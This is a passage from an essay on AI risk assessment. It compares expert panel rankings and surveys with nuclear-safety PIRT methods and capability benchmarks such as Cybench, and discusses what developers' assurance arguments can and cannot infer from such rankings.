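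AI systems also change faster than the rankings. In the tests that Murray and colleagues used as a reference in March 2025, the leading AI models could reliably solve only Cybench exercises that had taken the fastest human teams up to about half an hour. By the end of 2025, the top Cybench score was 82%. O'Brien and colleagues collected their last answers in March 2025 and noted on publication in May that new kinds of reasoning models had already raised problems the survey did not cover. The MIT study appeared seven months after its final round.

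A conditional question stays useful for longer. Murray and colleagues asked what would follow if a model could solve a given exercise, so a new model changes which answer applies without making the answers obsolete. The answers still depend on how skilled criminals are and how good companies' defences are, and participants complained that the scenario specified neither.

Reactor analysts can also compare a panel's ranking with a computer code that experiments have at least partly validated. Nothing similar exists for most AI risks. Murray and colleagues' chain of six components is a start, but experts or forecasters have to supply the main numbers, so a sensitivity analysis would mostly show the consequences of their opinions. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has the same limitation, with tens of parameters in a typical model and estimates for five levels of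 capability. But each expert has more time and gives a confidence interval as well as a best guess, so later evidence could at least show that an estimate was wrong.

AI models are easier to test than nuclear fuel. Many tests of a model need only a computer and a set of problems, while a single test of irradiated fuel can take years to prepare. Cybench, for example, tested eight models on its exercises in one study. Researchers can therefore test low-ranked capabilities regularly and repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out. This should weaken the bias that arises when sponsors test only what a panel has ranked highly.

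But a cheap test is useful only if it measures the right thing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, technical and in how they relate to society. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking exercises would not settle their experts' disagreement. They recommended studies that compare how well people do a harmful task with and without an AI model. These studies measure the danger more directly but need human participants.

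Quick tests also cover only some of the risks. A laboratory can test whether a model gives false information or helps with a cyberattack, but running a model through a set of problems won't show whether AI will concentrate power in a few companies or whether competition will lead developers to cut corners. If researchers mostly study what they can test quickly, these highly ranked risks could end up as neglected as the low-ranked phenomena in a PIRT.

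O'Brien and colleagues' formula also favors more tractable work. Nine of their top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, where $10 million might bring measurable progress in two years. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance, higher than most of the top 15, but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was 13.1 and it missed the list. The arcing-fault panel's formula had the opposite flaw, giving higher priority to experiments that were harder to do. O'Brien and colleagues partly corrected for their formula's bias by publishing a separate list of important but difficult areas.

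### What an assurance argument may infer

An assurance argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers and regulators who write or review these arguments for AI will be tempted to cite expert rankings, because there is little other evidence about many risks.

A high ranking can support the claim that developers should address a risk. If a large and varied panel ranks cyberattacks near the top, a developer whose argument does not mention them should explain why. This inference is fairly safe, because if the panel was wrong, the result is usually some unnecessary work.

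The reverse inference is much weaker, because a low score may mean either that experts think a risk is small or that the scale left out the relevant harm, as with the welfare of AI systems. A risk may be missing from the list because nobody qualified answered. Excluding a risk requires separate evidence, such as a test that the system could have failed.

Small differences in rank are also a weak basis for decisions. Scores of 3.44 for false information and 3.49 for competitive dynamics do not justify moving money from the first to the second. It is more reasonable to treat the top risks as a group and then ask which of them the system in question could affect.

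When experts give numbers, the argument should hold for each group of experts, not just for the overall average. Suppose a developer promises that its model will not raise criminals' chance of creating working malware above 40%, and the model can solve the 42-minute exercise. The model would pass on the average of all seven estimates (35.6%) and on Group B's average (27.7%), but fail on Group A's (41.5%). The developer would have to show why Group A is wrong, or add safeguards that would satisfy both groups.

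A ranking is also not evidence that a safeguard works. In the MIT study, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they imagined pragmatic mitigations. A developer could not cite this drop as proof that its own measures nearly halve the risk, because the experts did not know what those measures were. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask them which mitigations would be effective.
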